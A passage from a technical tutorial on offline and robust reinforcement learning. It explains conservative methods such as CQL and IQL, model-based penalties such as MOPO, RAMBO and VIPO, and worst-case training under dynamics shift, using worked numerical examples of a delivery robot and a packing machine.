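The penalty depends on how often an action appears in the data, as well as on whether it appears at all. If only 1% of the recorded turns had been to the right, the policy that always turns right would have had a penalty of $99\alpha$ instead of $9\alpha$. This may explain why, in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL did worse on mixtures of random and expert data as the random share grew.

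### Implicit Q-learning: never evaluate an unseen action

CQL still has to calculate the values of unseen actions in order to lower them. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, leaves them out of value learning entirely. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a state value $V$ and an action value $Q$ with two losses, both of which use only recorded actions:

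$$L_V=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbb 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$
$$L_Q=\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.5$, the first loss is an ordinary squared error and $V$ becomes the average value of the recorded actions. With $\tau=0.9$, an action valued above $V$ counts nine times as much as one equally far below it, which pulls $V$ upwards. The resulting $V$ is called an expectile. For the junction, it is 5.4 at $\tau=0.5$, 5.8 at 0.7, 7 at 0.9 and 8.7 at 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that the expectile approaches the value of the best recorded action as $\tau$ approaches 1.

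IQL needs the second loss because an expectile can be high due to either a good action or a lucky outcome. Suppose a log contains the worn bridge, which leads to the far side (worth 10) or a slip (worth 0) with equal probability. The 0.9-expectile of these outcomes is 9, although the bridge's expected value is 5. IQL therefore averages over outcomes in $L_Q$ and uses the expectile only to compare actions.

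To obtain a policy, IQL imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to good ones, by maximising

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

With $\beta=0$ the robot turns right 10% of the time, as in the log. This rises to 45% with $\beta=0.5$ and 86% with $\beta=1$. The policy network can still output an action that isn't in the log. If it represents its choice as a single bell curve over steering angles, the center of the curve may fall between left and right and steer the robot toward the track.

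### Setting the strength

Each method has one or two settings that move it between ordinary Q-learning and imitation, but IQL avoids unseen actions when learning values, whatever its settings.

| Method | Setting | Closer to Q-learning | Closer to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Number of proposals $n$, largest adjustment $\Phi$ | Many proposals, large adjustments | One proposal, no adjustment |
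| BEAR | Limit on the discrepancy | High | Low |
| CQL | Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Near 0 | High |
| IQL | Expectile $\tau$, weight $\beta$ | $\tau$ near 1, high $\beta$ | $\tau=0.5$, $\beta=0$ |

At the junction, CQL's best policy for a given $\alpha$ turns right with the probability $q$ that maximises

$$5+4q-\alpha\Big(\frac{q^2}{0.1}+\frac{(1-q)^2}{0.9}-1\Big).$$

Up to $\alpha=0.2$, the robot always turns right. It turns right 46% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$ and 19% at $\alpha=2$, and the rate approaches the log's 10% as the penalty grows. But this calculation leaves out the track, and a very small penalty might not protect a neural network against it.

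The gap between predicted and real value shows whether the penalty is too weak or too strong. Kumar and colleagues measured this gap for several methods on three Hopper datasets. The second column shows results for a version of CQL that lowers the values of the policy's actions without raising those of the recorded actions. The last column shows results for using the lowest estimate of 20 value networks with no other penalty.

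| Dataset | CQL | CQL, lowering only | BEAR | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | +66 | +24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +1,399 | +2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +4 | +885,000 |

If the penalty is too weak, the value estimates keep rising during training while the actual return stagnates or falls. A penalty that is too strong keeps the estimates far below the policy's actual return, and the policy chooses actions in nearly the same proportions as the logged data.

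An engineer with no access to the environment can compare the estimates with the discounted returns recorded from the same states. Estimates somewhat above the recorded returns are not alarming, because a better policy should earn more. Estimates that exceed the best recorded returns and continue to rise suggest that the penalty is too weak. A cautious engineer starts with a strong penalty, relaxes it until the estimates become unstable, then goes back to the previous setting. If a few supervised trials are possible, they give the real return for comparison.

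For CQL with continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ automatically during training. The engineer sets a target for the difference between the two averages in the penalty, and $\alpha$ rises while the difference is above the target. For IQL, Kostrikov and colleagues used $\tau=0.7$ and $\beta=3$ for walking robots, and $\tau=0.9$ and $\beta=10$ for mazes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends $\tau=0.7$ as a compromise between using the best recorded actions and fitting the noise in a finite sample. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting $\tau$ too high lowered IQL's total return by 16.2%, and leaving out reward normalisation lowered it by 17.2%.

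Training length also matters. BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long runs, and the CQL paper describes finding a reliable rule for when to stop training as an open problem.

### Joining parts of different trajectories

A common objection is that a conservative agent can only imitate its data. Early results gave this some support. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had collected the data, the offline methods of the time failed to outperform that policy.

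However, an agent that stays within recorded actions can combine them in new ways. Suppose the robot starts at a depot, where it can take a road worth 6 or drive to the junction. In the log, every trip from the depot to the junction then turned left and earned 5. The trips that turned right and earned 9 all came from a harbour. Every step from the depot to the delivery worth 9 is therefore in the log, even though no recorded trip took the whole route.

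Imitation and one-step methods cannot reliably find this route. A one-step method calculates the values of the recorded behaviour and improves on them once, so it gives the junction its average value of 5.4 and takes the road. An agent that bootstraps repeatedly from the best recorded action gives the junction a value of 9 and propagates this value back to the depot. For IQL, the result depends on $\tau$. At 0.7 the junction is worth 5.8 and the robot takes the road, but at 0.9 it is worth 7 and the robot drives to the junction.

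Kostrikov and colleagues tested this in a small U-shaped maze, using data from one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. Each move had a 25% chance of failing and taking the agent to a random place. The one-step method's values faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor. IQL with $\tau=0.95$ learned values close to the optimal ones.

The same difference appeared in larger mazes with a simulated ant, where few or none of the recorded trajectories were close to optimal. On the two datasets from the largest maze, imitation and the one-step method scored 0, CQL about 15, and IQL 40 and 48. Higher values of $\tau$ gave better results there.

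Joining trajectories works only if they meet, either in the same state or in states that the network treats as similar. It also requires the mediocre trajectories. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes deleting episodes with below-average rewards before training, so that poor data does not hold the policy back. In the robot's log, such a filter would delete the trips worth 5, which are the only evidence that the depot leads to the junction.

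### Where the methods stand now

*VIPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares CQL and IQL with newer methods on 12 datasets from three simulated walking robots. The VIPO method uses a learned model and penalises uncertainty. The table shows each method's scores averaged over the robots, where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Data collected by | CQL | IQL | VIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random policy | 14.0 | 11.5 | 32.0 |
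| A partly trained policy | 62.8 | 64.0 | 93.6 |
| An agent during its training | 69.5 | 70.9 | 95.1 |
| A partly trained policy and an expert | 100.3 | 95.9 | 113.6 |
| All 12 datasets | 61.6 | 60.6 | 83.6 |

CQL and IQL are well behind on these tasks, though less so when the data includes expert behaviour. Ni and colleagues' 2026 comparison has the same CQL figures, so it does not independently confirm them. It also includes EDAC, a newer conservative method with no model, which averaged 76.0, so much of the gap may come from better value estimates rather than from the models. Published scores can also overstate how well the methods work. Ni and colleagues, for example, followed common practice and tuned their settings by running policies in the real environment, which an engineer with only offline data cannot do.

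IQL has remained more competitive in the ant mazes. It originally averaged 63.0 over six datasets, close to the 64.9 of the best model-based method in the 2026 comparison, although the two figures come from different experiments. BCQ and BEAR appear in neither recent table and are now mainly of historical interest.

Some agents built for changing rewards have also adopted IQL's way of learning values. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that standard forward-backward representations often predicted negative numbers of future visits, which are impossible. A CQL-style penalty corrected this only partly. Their own agent, which uses IQL's expectile loss, gave more plausible values, but it also has a different network design and policy, so the loss may not explain all of the improvement.

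IQL is a sensible first baseline for a new fixed dataset. It needs no model of the recorded behaviour, and in the 2021 experiments it trained in 20 minutes, compared with 80 for CQL. Its protection does not automatically extend to a value-aware agent, because a learned model can also lead the agent to states outside the data. All four methods bootstrap only from recorded next states, which usually have at least one recorded action for comparison.

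## Penalising the model where the data runs out

Since 2020, researchers have mainly handled imagined states outside the data by treating them as worse than the model predicts. The early methods use next-state models. Some newer ones build the same conservatism into a value-aware loss.

### Four ways to add a penalty

MOReL (2020) trains an ensemble on the log and takes the largest difference between any two predictions as its uncertainty $u(s,a)$. Wherever this exceeds a threshold, the model sends the agent to an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where it loses $\kappa$ at every step. On the packing machine, whose log has no high-speed trial, high speed would be worth

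$$11+0.5\times\frac{-\kappa}{1-0.5}=11-\kappa.$$

Normal speed is worth 16, so the agent avoids high speed even if $\kappa=0$.

MOPO (2020) has no threshold. It subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from every imagined reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Suppose five models predict jam probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at high speed, and of 0.48 to 0.52 in steps of 0.01 at normal speed. The standard deviations are 0.283 and 0.014. If the agent plans with the average prediction, which is 0.5 at both speeds, the value of each speed is its reward divided by 0.625. With $\lambda=5$, the penalty lowers the reward at high speed from 11 to $11-5\times0.283=9.59$, and the value of high speed from 17.6 to 15.3.

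| | Normal speed | High speed, earning 11 | High speed, earning 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 16.0 | 17.6 | 22.4 |
| $\lambda=5$ | 15.9 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| $\lambda=20$ | 15.5 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| True value | 16.0 | 14.7 | 18.7 |

Without a penalty, the agent wrongly chooses high speed when high speed earns 11. With $\lambda=20$, it wrongly stays at normal speed when high speed earns 14. Any $\lambda$ between about 3.7 and 14.9 gives the right choice in both cases, but the engineer cannot work out this range from the log, because the range depends on how often high speed really jams the machine.

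The measure of uncertainty matters too. Chen and colleagues describe MOPO as using the largest amount of randomness that any model in the ensemble predicts. This would be useless on the packing machine because, at each speed, one of the five models predicts a jam probability of exactly 0.5, the most random prediction possible. Both speeds would get the same penalty, and the agent would choose high speed whatever the value of $\lambda$.

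The two penalties also suit different rollout lengths. MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps despite large model errors because, according to Ni and colleagues, it never bootstraps from an uncertain region. MOPO still uses the values of uncertain states, and its rollouts usually stop after one to five steps.

COMBO (2021) needs no measure of uncertainty. It applies CQL's penalty to imagined states and actions, lowering their values and raising those of recorded ones:

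$$\beta\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{rollouts}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{both}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The drawback is that COMBO also lowers the values of imagined situations that the model predicts correctly, if they are more common in the rollouts than in the log.

RAMBO (2022) trains the model as an opponent of the policy:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\hat M}\Big\{\lambda J_{\hat M}(\pi)-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big]\Big\}$$

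The first term pushes the model towards predictions under which the policy earns little, and the second keeps it close to the data. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, found this balance hard to control. RAMBO's original weight was $\lambda=0.0003$. On one dataset from the HalfCheetah robot, weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 gave almost the same value estimates, so the first term made little difference. Weights of 0.05 and 0.1 ruined the training by driving the estimates to enormous negative numbers.

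In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the four methods had average scores between 64 and 70 on the usual 12 datasets from simulated walking robots, well below newer methods. Their designs are still useful to borrow from.

### Conservatism in a value-aware loss

Qiao and colleagues moved RAMBO's pessimism into a value-aware loss. For each recorded next state $s'_i$, their agent ROMI samples states within a distance $\xi$ and takes the lowest value it finds as the target:

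$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\sum_{s'}\hat M(s'\mid s_i,a_i)\,V(s')-\min_{\tilde s\in U_\xi(s'_i)}V(\tilde s)\Big)^2$$

With $\xi=0$, this is the IterVAML loss. Suppose a recorded step took the delivery robot to a point on the towpath with value 10, and a point half a metre nearer the water has value 6. If $\xi$ is half a metre, the loss trains the model to predict a next state with value 6. A worse state a metre away would not affect the target.

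However, a state worth 6 could be anywhere on the map, so the next imagined step could start from the wrong place. ROMI therefore uses this loss only indirectly. It trains the model by maximum likelihood, with a separate weight for each recorded transition, and adjusts the weights to lower the trained model's value loss. On two datasets, Qiao and colleagues trained the model on the value loss alone, and both its predictions and the agent's returns got worse.

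ROMI's training stayed stable for every $\xi$ tested between 0.01 and 10, and a larger $\xi$ lowered its value estimates, as intended. It averaged 79.5 on the 12 walking datasets, compared with 67.0 for RAMBO. Its lead over MOBILE is less certain because Qiao and colleagues stopped all methods after a million training steps, when MOBILE averaged 71.5. With its usual three million steps, MOBILE averages 80.0. On nine datasets from more deterministic policies, ROMI averaged 52.5, barely more than CQL's 51.8.

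VIPO uses values to check the model. Chen and colleagues estimate the value of the recorded behaviour twice, once directly from the log ($V_d$) and once with Bellman updates in the learned model ($V_m$). If the model is correct, the two should agree, so they add the squared difference to the usual likelihood loss:

$$-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\hat M(s',r\mid s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\big(V_d(s)-V_m(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

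The penalty applies to the model during its training, while MOPO's applies to the agent's rewards. On the packing machine, the running state has a value of 16 according to the log and 14.3 under a model with a jam probability of 0.8. The difference adds $1.7^2\lambda\approx2.9\lambda$ to the loss.

Both estimates concern the recorded behaviour, which never includes high speed, so the model can predict anything about high speed without increasing this loss. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, VIPO's target is proper value equivalence for only the policy that produced the log. An agent that departs from that policy needs further protection, and Chen and colleagues present their loss as an addition to existing conservative methods.

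Adding it to MOPO raised the average score on the walking datasets from 70.3 to 76.5, still below the full VIPO agent's 83.6. The whole gain came from two Hopper datasets, and scores on the other ten fell slightly on average.

### Planning with values alone

Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, went further and trained a model on values only. Their agent learns from a fixed dataset to reach any state that a user names as the goal. If every step before the goal costs 1, a recorded state that came $d$ steps before the goal has the return

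$$R(d)=-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $d=50$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is $-39.5$. The agent can read such targets directly from the log, treating any later state in an episode as the goal, so it does not need bootstrapping. The training replays $H$ recorded actions in the model and compares the value of each imagined hidden state $\hat z$ with the return from the real state at that moment:

$$\frac1{H+1}\sum_{h=0}^{H}\big(V(\hat z_{t+h},z_g)-R_{t+h}\big)^2$$

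Here $z_g$ is the encoded goal. No term compares the imagined hidden state with the real one.

To keep the planner near the data, VPFlow has it search over vectors of random noise. A policy network turns each vector into a short sequence of actions that resembles the recorded ones. A planner that adjusts the actions directly can soon reach combinations that nobody recorded, where the value function is unreliable.

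VPFlow reached the goal in 63.2% of episodes on 17 datasets with numerical states, compared with 32.9% for the best simple baseline. On 13 datasets with images, the rates were 37.6% and 27.5%. It also beat TD-MPC2 and two planners that predict hidden states. A version of VPFlow that was also trained to predict the next hidden state did so with orders of magnitude less error, but it reached the goal less often. A model can make large errors of this kind and still keep useful information, since two hidden states can differ in ways that the value network ignores.

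This is strong evidence for value-aware planning from a fixed dataset. It also involves a kind of reward change, because each new goal is a new reward and VPFlow trains on many goals. But the dynamics were the same in training and testing. The returns also count the steps of recorded routes, so a state looks further from the goal than it is if most recorded trips from it took a detour.

### Ending a rollout at the edge of the data

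An agent can also end an imagined rollout when it leaves familiar states, instead of lowering values. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) did this for agents that learn by acting, ending each rollout when ensemble disagreement passed a threshold. The paper's guarantee also requires the real trajectory to stay in the region where the model is accurate. The agent cannot observe that trajectory while it is imagining, so it checks only the imagined one. After a dynamics shift, an imagined rollout may stay among familiar states while the real machine overheats.

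Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the usual model with an energy function, a network that gives a low number to plausible transitions and a high one to implausible transitions:

$$\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\propto e^{-E(s,a,s')}$$

Unlike a model trained on squared error, the energy model can represent several separate outcomes. It learns by comparing recorded next states with false ones. Random false states are too easy to recognise, because real states usually occupy only a thin part, called the data manifold, of the space of possible values. Fang and colleagues therefore compress a recorded state into a short code, alter the code slightly, move it towards lower energy and convert it back into a false state that looks almost real. The network then has to learn a tight boundary around the data.

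To predict a next state, the agent starts with a guess and adjusts it towards lower energy. If the energy is still above a threshold $\delta$ at the end, the rollout stops. A second safeguard uses $M$ energy models. If $q_i$ is the average value of the next states that model $i$ proposes, the target for the value function is

$$r-\lambda\,\operatorname{std}_i(q_i)+\gamma\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M q_i.$$

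This penalises only disagreements that affect value. If some models predict a jam at the infeed and others at the outfeed, and both jams are worth 8, the penalty is zero. A penalty on values also suits value-aware agents because separately trained models can encode the same situation as different hidden states. The engineer therefore can't tell whether the models disagree by comparing their hidden states, but can compare the values they predict.

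Fang and colleagues' formula assigns a value of 0 to any next state beyond the threshold, which is cautious when rewards are positive. But in a task with a reward of −1 per step, the highest possible value is 0, so the agent would learn to seek out the edge of the data. Using the lowest possible value instead, as a strict version of MOReL would, avoids this. Fang and colleagues report higher returns on standard tasks, especially where the dynamics are irregular or the data is sparse.

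### The case against conservatism

Ni and colleagues argue that an agent should prepare for the average plausible model instead of the worst one. Their agent NEUBAY looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{m\sim P_{\mathcal D}}\big[J_m(\pi)\big],$$

where $P_{\mathcal D}$ gives the probability of each model in light of the data. In practice, this is an ensemble of 100 next-state models with equal weights. Each rollout uses one model from start to finish, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to work out which model it is facing and act accordingly.

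Their example of a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms, shows how much an agent can gain this way. The data consists of 1,000 pulls of the arm that pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the trained agent then gets 100 pulls. The models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the seen one, so an agent with a large uncertainty penalty keeps to the seen arm and earns 50 on average.

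Suppose another agent pulls the unseen arm ten times and then stays with the better arm. If the unseen arm has a payout rate of 0.3, the agent's expected total payout is $10\times0.3+90\times0.5=48$. The table gives the same calculation for all five payout rates that Ni and colleagues tested, assuming the agent always identifies the better arm.

| Payout of the unseen arm | Always the seen arm | Ten trials first |
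|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 48 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 |

Ten pulls can't reliably distinguish a rate of 0.55 from 0.5, but confusing the two lowers the expected total reward by less than 5. If all five rates are equally likely, trying the arm raises the average total from 50 to 63.4. NEUBAY learns for itself how to explore, and its measured returns followed the same pattern.

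The example favours exploration because a bad pull loses at most one payout and the agent has many pulls left to benefit from what it learns. The data contains nothing about the unseen arm, so the spread in the models' guesses about it comes from their random starting weights. If all the models had happened to predict a low payout, the agent would have had no reason to try the arm. Ni and colleagues also proved that averaging can beat worst-case planning by a definite margin, but their proof constructs a suitable case and does not show how common such cases are.

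On larger tasks, NEUBAY also needs long rollouts of 64 to 512 steps to limit overestimation. Fixing the rollout length at 256 steps lowered its average on the 12 walking datasets from 80.1 to 70.6. The average fell to 24.8 with 10 steps and 14.8 with 3.

Such rollouts are feasible partly because of layer normalisation, which rescales the $k$ numbers in the model's last hidden layer to a fixed overall size. If $W$ is the weight matrix that turns them into a predicted change of state, that change is at most $\sqrt k\,\lVert W\rVert$ per step. The imagined state's distance from its starting point can therefore grow at most linearly with the number of steps. Without layer normalisation, errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

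NEUBAY's average was below that of the best conservative model-based method on all four groups of tasks:

| Task | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| Walking robots, more deterministic data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Robotic arm | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| Ant mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY's results varied with the type of dataset, which these averages don't show. It had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only three of these leads were statistically significant. It was among the statistically best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour, and on 5 of the 7 with mediocre behaviour and moderate coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage, where conservative methods still have their clearest advantage.

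The scores on walking robots only weakly support the bandit argument, since a version of NEUBAY without memory did almost as well on the first group (75.8) and slightly better on the second (66.8). Adapting during an episode therefore contributed little on these tasks. Memory was essential in the ant mazes, where removing it cut the average score over four mazes from 43.2 to 1.3.

The results are also stronger evidence against heavy penalties than against light ones. On the 12 walking datasets, a penalty weight of 0.2 left the average at 80.4, while a weight of 5 lowered it to 57.4. In the four mazes, however, even the smallest penalty cut the average to 5.0. LEQ, the best method in the mazes, is also conservative, but it gives more weight to its lower value estimates instead of subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward. The form of conservatism can therefore matter as much as its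 strength.

A method can use long rollouts and still be conservative. Ni and colleagues point to ADM-v2 (2026), which combines an uncertainty penalty with full-episode rollouts and also performs well.

### Choosing a method

The first question is how much damage a bad action could do. In the bandit calculation, trying the unseen arm gained 13.4 on average. If the first pull also had a 5% chance of breaking the machine, exploring would no longer be worthwhile once the damage exceeded about $13.4/0.05=268$, more than five times what the cautious agent earns in an episode. An engineer who cannot put a limit on the damage should assume it is large.

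Data quality is how well the recorded behaviour performed, which the engineer can judge from the recorded returns. Coverage depends more on how varied the behaviour was. A log from one nearly deterministic controller is narrow even if it has a million steps, while a log from several controllers, or from an agent during training, is usually broader.

| Data | Bad actions are cheap and reversible | Bad actions are costly |
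|---|---|---|
| Poor behaviour | Average over models, with memory, long rollouts and little or no penalty | Block unfamiliar actions as MOReL does, and collect better data under supervision |
| Mediocre behaviour, moderate coverage | Compare NEUBAY with a lightly penalised version | Penalise disagreement about values and stop rollouts at the edge of the data |
| Mediocre or good behaviour, narrow coverage | Use a conservative method such as VIPO, or LEQ for mazes | Stay close to recorded actions, for example with a search like VPFlow's |

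The left column assumes that the agent can adapt during use. If each episode allows only one attempt, exploring has no later benefit and the conservative choice is safer. The approach in the right column cannot make a narrow log safe in every respect, because no penalty can supply the missing data about an overheated motor.

The evidence favours training a value-aware agent's model with a prediction loss as well as a value-based one. ROMI needed likelihood training to keep its rollouts realistic, and VIPO adds its value check to a likelihood loss. VPFlow succeeded without state prediction, but it had exact returns for many goals and a search that kept its actions close to the data. An engineer with a single reward and bootstrapped values has neither advantage by default, and should keep a next-state or observation loss unless a trial shows that it lowers performance.

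## Training for dynamics that differ at deployment

A conservative agent avoids actions that its data does not cover. But after a dynamics shift, a well-covered action can lead to a state that the data does not cover. When the delivery robot's bridge collapses into the flooded area, the data still covers crossing, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions leaves the value of crossing at 9.

Some methods also lower the values of unfamiliar states. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) reports better results from this than from penalising unfamiliar actions alone. Lowering these values would not stop the robot from crossing, because its old model never predicts the flooded area. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) slightly alters recorded states and trains the policy to choose actions that lead back to familiar ones, which helps only if a familiar state is within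 reach.

Conservatism can even prevent an agent from compensating for a fault. Suppose the robot's log contains only steering commands of about 10 degrees at one bend, and a fault then halves every command. The robot now has to command 20 degrees to steer 10. A conservative method keeps the command near 10, so the robot steers 5 degrees and misses the bend. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, state that this failure occurs when the necessary commands lie further from the recorded behaviour than the method allows. If the log contains such commands and their results under the fault, offline training may be enough.

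### The worst-case update

Robust training replaces the single learned dynamics with a set of possible dynamics, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. This problem is a robust Markov decision process. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a game between a controller, who picks the policy, and an adversary, who knows the policy and picks the dynamics. If the set is too small, the agent is unprepared for changes that may well happen, but enlarging it too much makes the agent give up reward to guard against changes that never happen.

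A common choice is every next-state distribution $P$ within a total-variation distance $\rho$ of the training dynamics $M$:

$$\mathcal U_\rho(s,a)=\Big\{P:\ \tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s')-M(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le\rho\Big\}$$

Total-variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move between outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. If wear raises the probability of a slip from 0.1 to 0.3, the distance is 0.2. The worst-case Bellman update uses the least favourable distribution in the set:

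$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\,\mathcal U_\rho(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

This update picks the worst distribution for each state and action separately. The assumption that these choices are independent is called rectangularity, and it can make the agent too cautious. Suppose a route worth 10 crosses two bridges, each normally safe with probability 0.9. Wind lowers this to 0.7 on one bridge or the other, depending on its direction, but never on both. The route is then worth $0.9\times0.7\times10=6.3$, better than the safe road's 6. A rectangular set allows both bridges to be at their worst on the same trip, which gives $0.7\times0.7\times10=4.9$, so the robot takes the road.

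Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by ordinary Bellman updates. Wang and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, solving the worst-case Bellman equation gives an optimal robust policy that needs no memory. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, note that without rectangularity the problem can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. They also state that a robust policy earns at least its worst-case value if the real dynamics lie in the uncertainty set. This guarantee does not cover dynamics outside the set.

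### Which states the worst case may include

For the bridge, the worst distribution within radius $\rho$ takes $\rho$ of probability from the far side, worth 10, and gives it to the worst state allowed, such as a slip, worth 0. If that state has the value $m$, the bridge is worth

$$9-\rho\,(10-m).$$

With $\rho=0.2$, the result depends on whether the set may include states that are missing from the data:

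| States the worst case may use | Far side | Slip | Flooded area | Value of the bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only states in the data | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | 7 | Bridge |
| The flooded area as well | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | Road |

The road gives its reward of 6 immediately, so a change in the dynamics cannot lower its value. The robot keeps crossing up to a radius of 0.3 if the set contains only recorded states, but stops crossing at 0.1 if the set also contains the flooded area.

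The cautious robot refuses the bridge and gets a return of 6 per trip. Trying to cross gives 9 if the bridge is intact and $-20$ if it has collapsed. The cautious robot therefore does better on average if the chance of finding the bridge collapsed is above $3/29$, or about 10%.

The second row of the table also assumes that the agent knows the flooded area is worth $-20$. If its value network outputs $+12$ for that area, the agent still treats a slip as the worst state and still values the bridge at 7. Robust training therefore still needs correct or pessimistic values in unfamiliar states.

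The choice of distance can exclude new states without the engineer noticing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if an outcome that had zero probability in training becomes possible, so a set based on it cannot include the flooded area, however large its radius. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier studies defined even total-variation sets in a way that ruled out new outcomes.

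Robust training can overestimate the worst case when it uses a value-aware model. A model that predicts the ferry landing, worth 9, gives the bridge the correct average value. But if the set contains only outcomes that the model predicts for the bridge, probability cannot move to a worse outcome, and the bridge stays at 9 whatever the radius. With the real outcomes and a radius of 0.35, the bridge would be worth 5.5 and the robot would take the road. The error almost disappears if the set may use any recorded state. At a radius of 0.2, the landing model then gives $0.8\times9=7.2$, while the real outcomes give 7. An engineer who wants to train a value-aware agent robustly should therefore define the set over all recorded states or use a model that represents the separate outcomes.

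### The curse of support shift

Lu and colleagues (2024, revised July 2026) proved that even an agent that learns by acting cannot always fill the gaps in its data if it may act only in the training environment.

Their example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives none. An episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. In training, the good state always leads back to itself, so the agent never reaches the bad one. From the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state. The environment has two versions that differ only in which action that is.

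The agent is judged by its return under the worst dynamics within radius $\rho$, and these dynamics do lead to the bad state. Suppose $\rho=0.2$, and that under the training dynamics the two actions return the agent from there to the good state with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. After the first step, the worst dynamics put the agent in the bad state with probability 0.2. Taking the wrong action there lowers the agent's chance of a final reward by 0.4, so the expected return falls by $0.2\times0.4=0.08$, from 2.56 to 2.48.

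Training produces exactly the same data in both versions, so the agent can only guess. Whatever its rule for guessing, it loses an average of at least 0.04 per episode in one of the two versions. The usual measure of this loss is the regret over $K$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_\rho^*(s_1)-V_\rho^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big]$$

Here $V_\rho$ is the return under the worst dynamics in the set, $V_\rho^*$ is its highest achievable value, and $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$. A successful learner's regret grows more slowly than $K$, because its mistakes become rarer or smaller. In this example the agent is still guessing after a million episodes, and its regret is at least 40,000. For longer episodes of $H$ steps, Lu and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret proportional to $\rho HK$. They call the problem the curse of support shift. Farhat and colleagues found the same obstacle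 in games with several learning agents.

The theorem does not apply if the engineer can start the agent in any state, or has a dataset that covers the bad state. A few trials in the bad state would show which action is better there. An engineer with a simulator should therefore start some training episodes in states that the agent would not reach on its own, such as when a robot is lying on its side.

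States that the agent almost never reaches in training are nearly as bad as states missing from the training data. Lu and colleagues changed the example so that the good state leads to the bad one with probability $2^{-H}$. Every state is then in the support of the training data, but the agent needs an average of about a million steps to visit the bad state once if $H=20$, and about a trillion if $H=40$.

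In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a state hardly matters because the agent rarely reaches it, but here the deployment dynamics may lead to it often. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures this danger with the supremal visitation ratio, the largest ratio of how often the agent visits a state under the possible deployment dynamics to how often it visits that state under the training dynamics. If slips occur once in 10,000 steps in training and once in 10 after deployment, the ratio is at least 1,000. It resembles the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$, except that the dynamics change instead of the policy.

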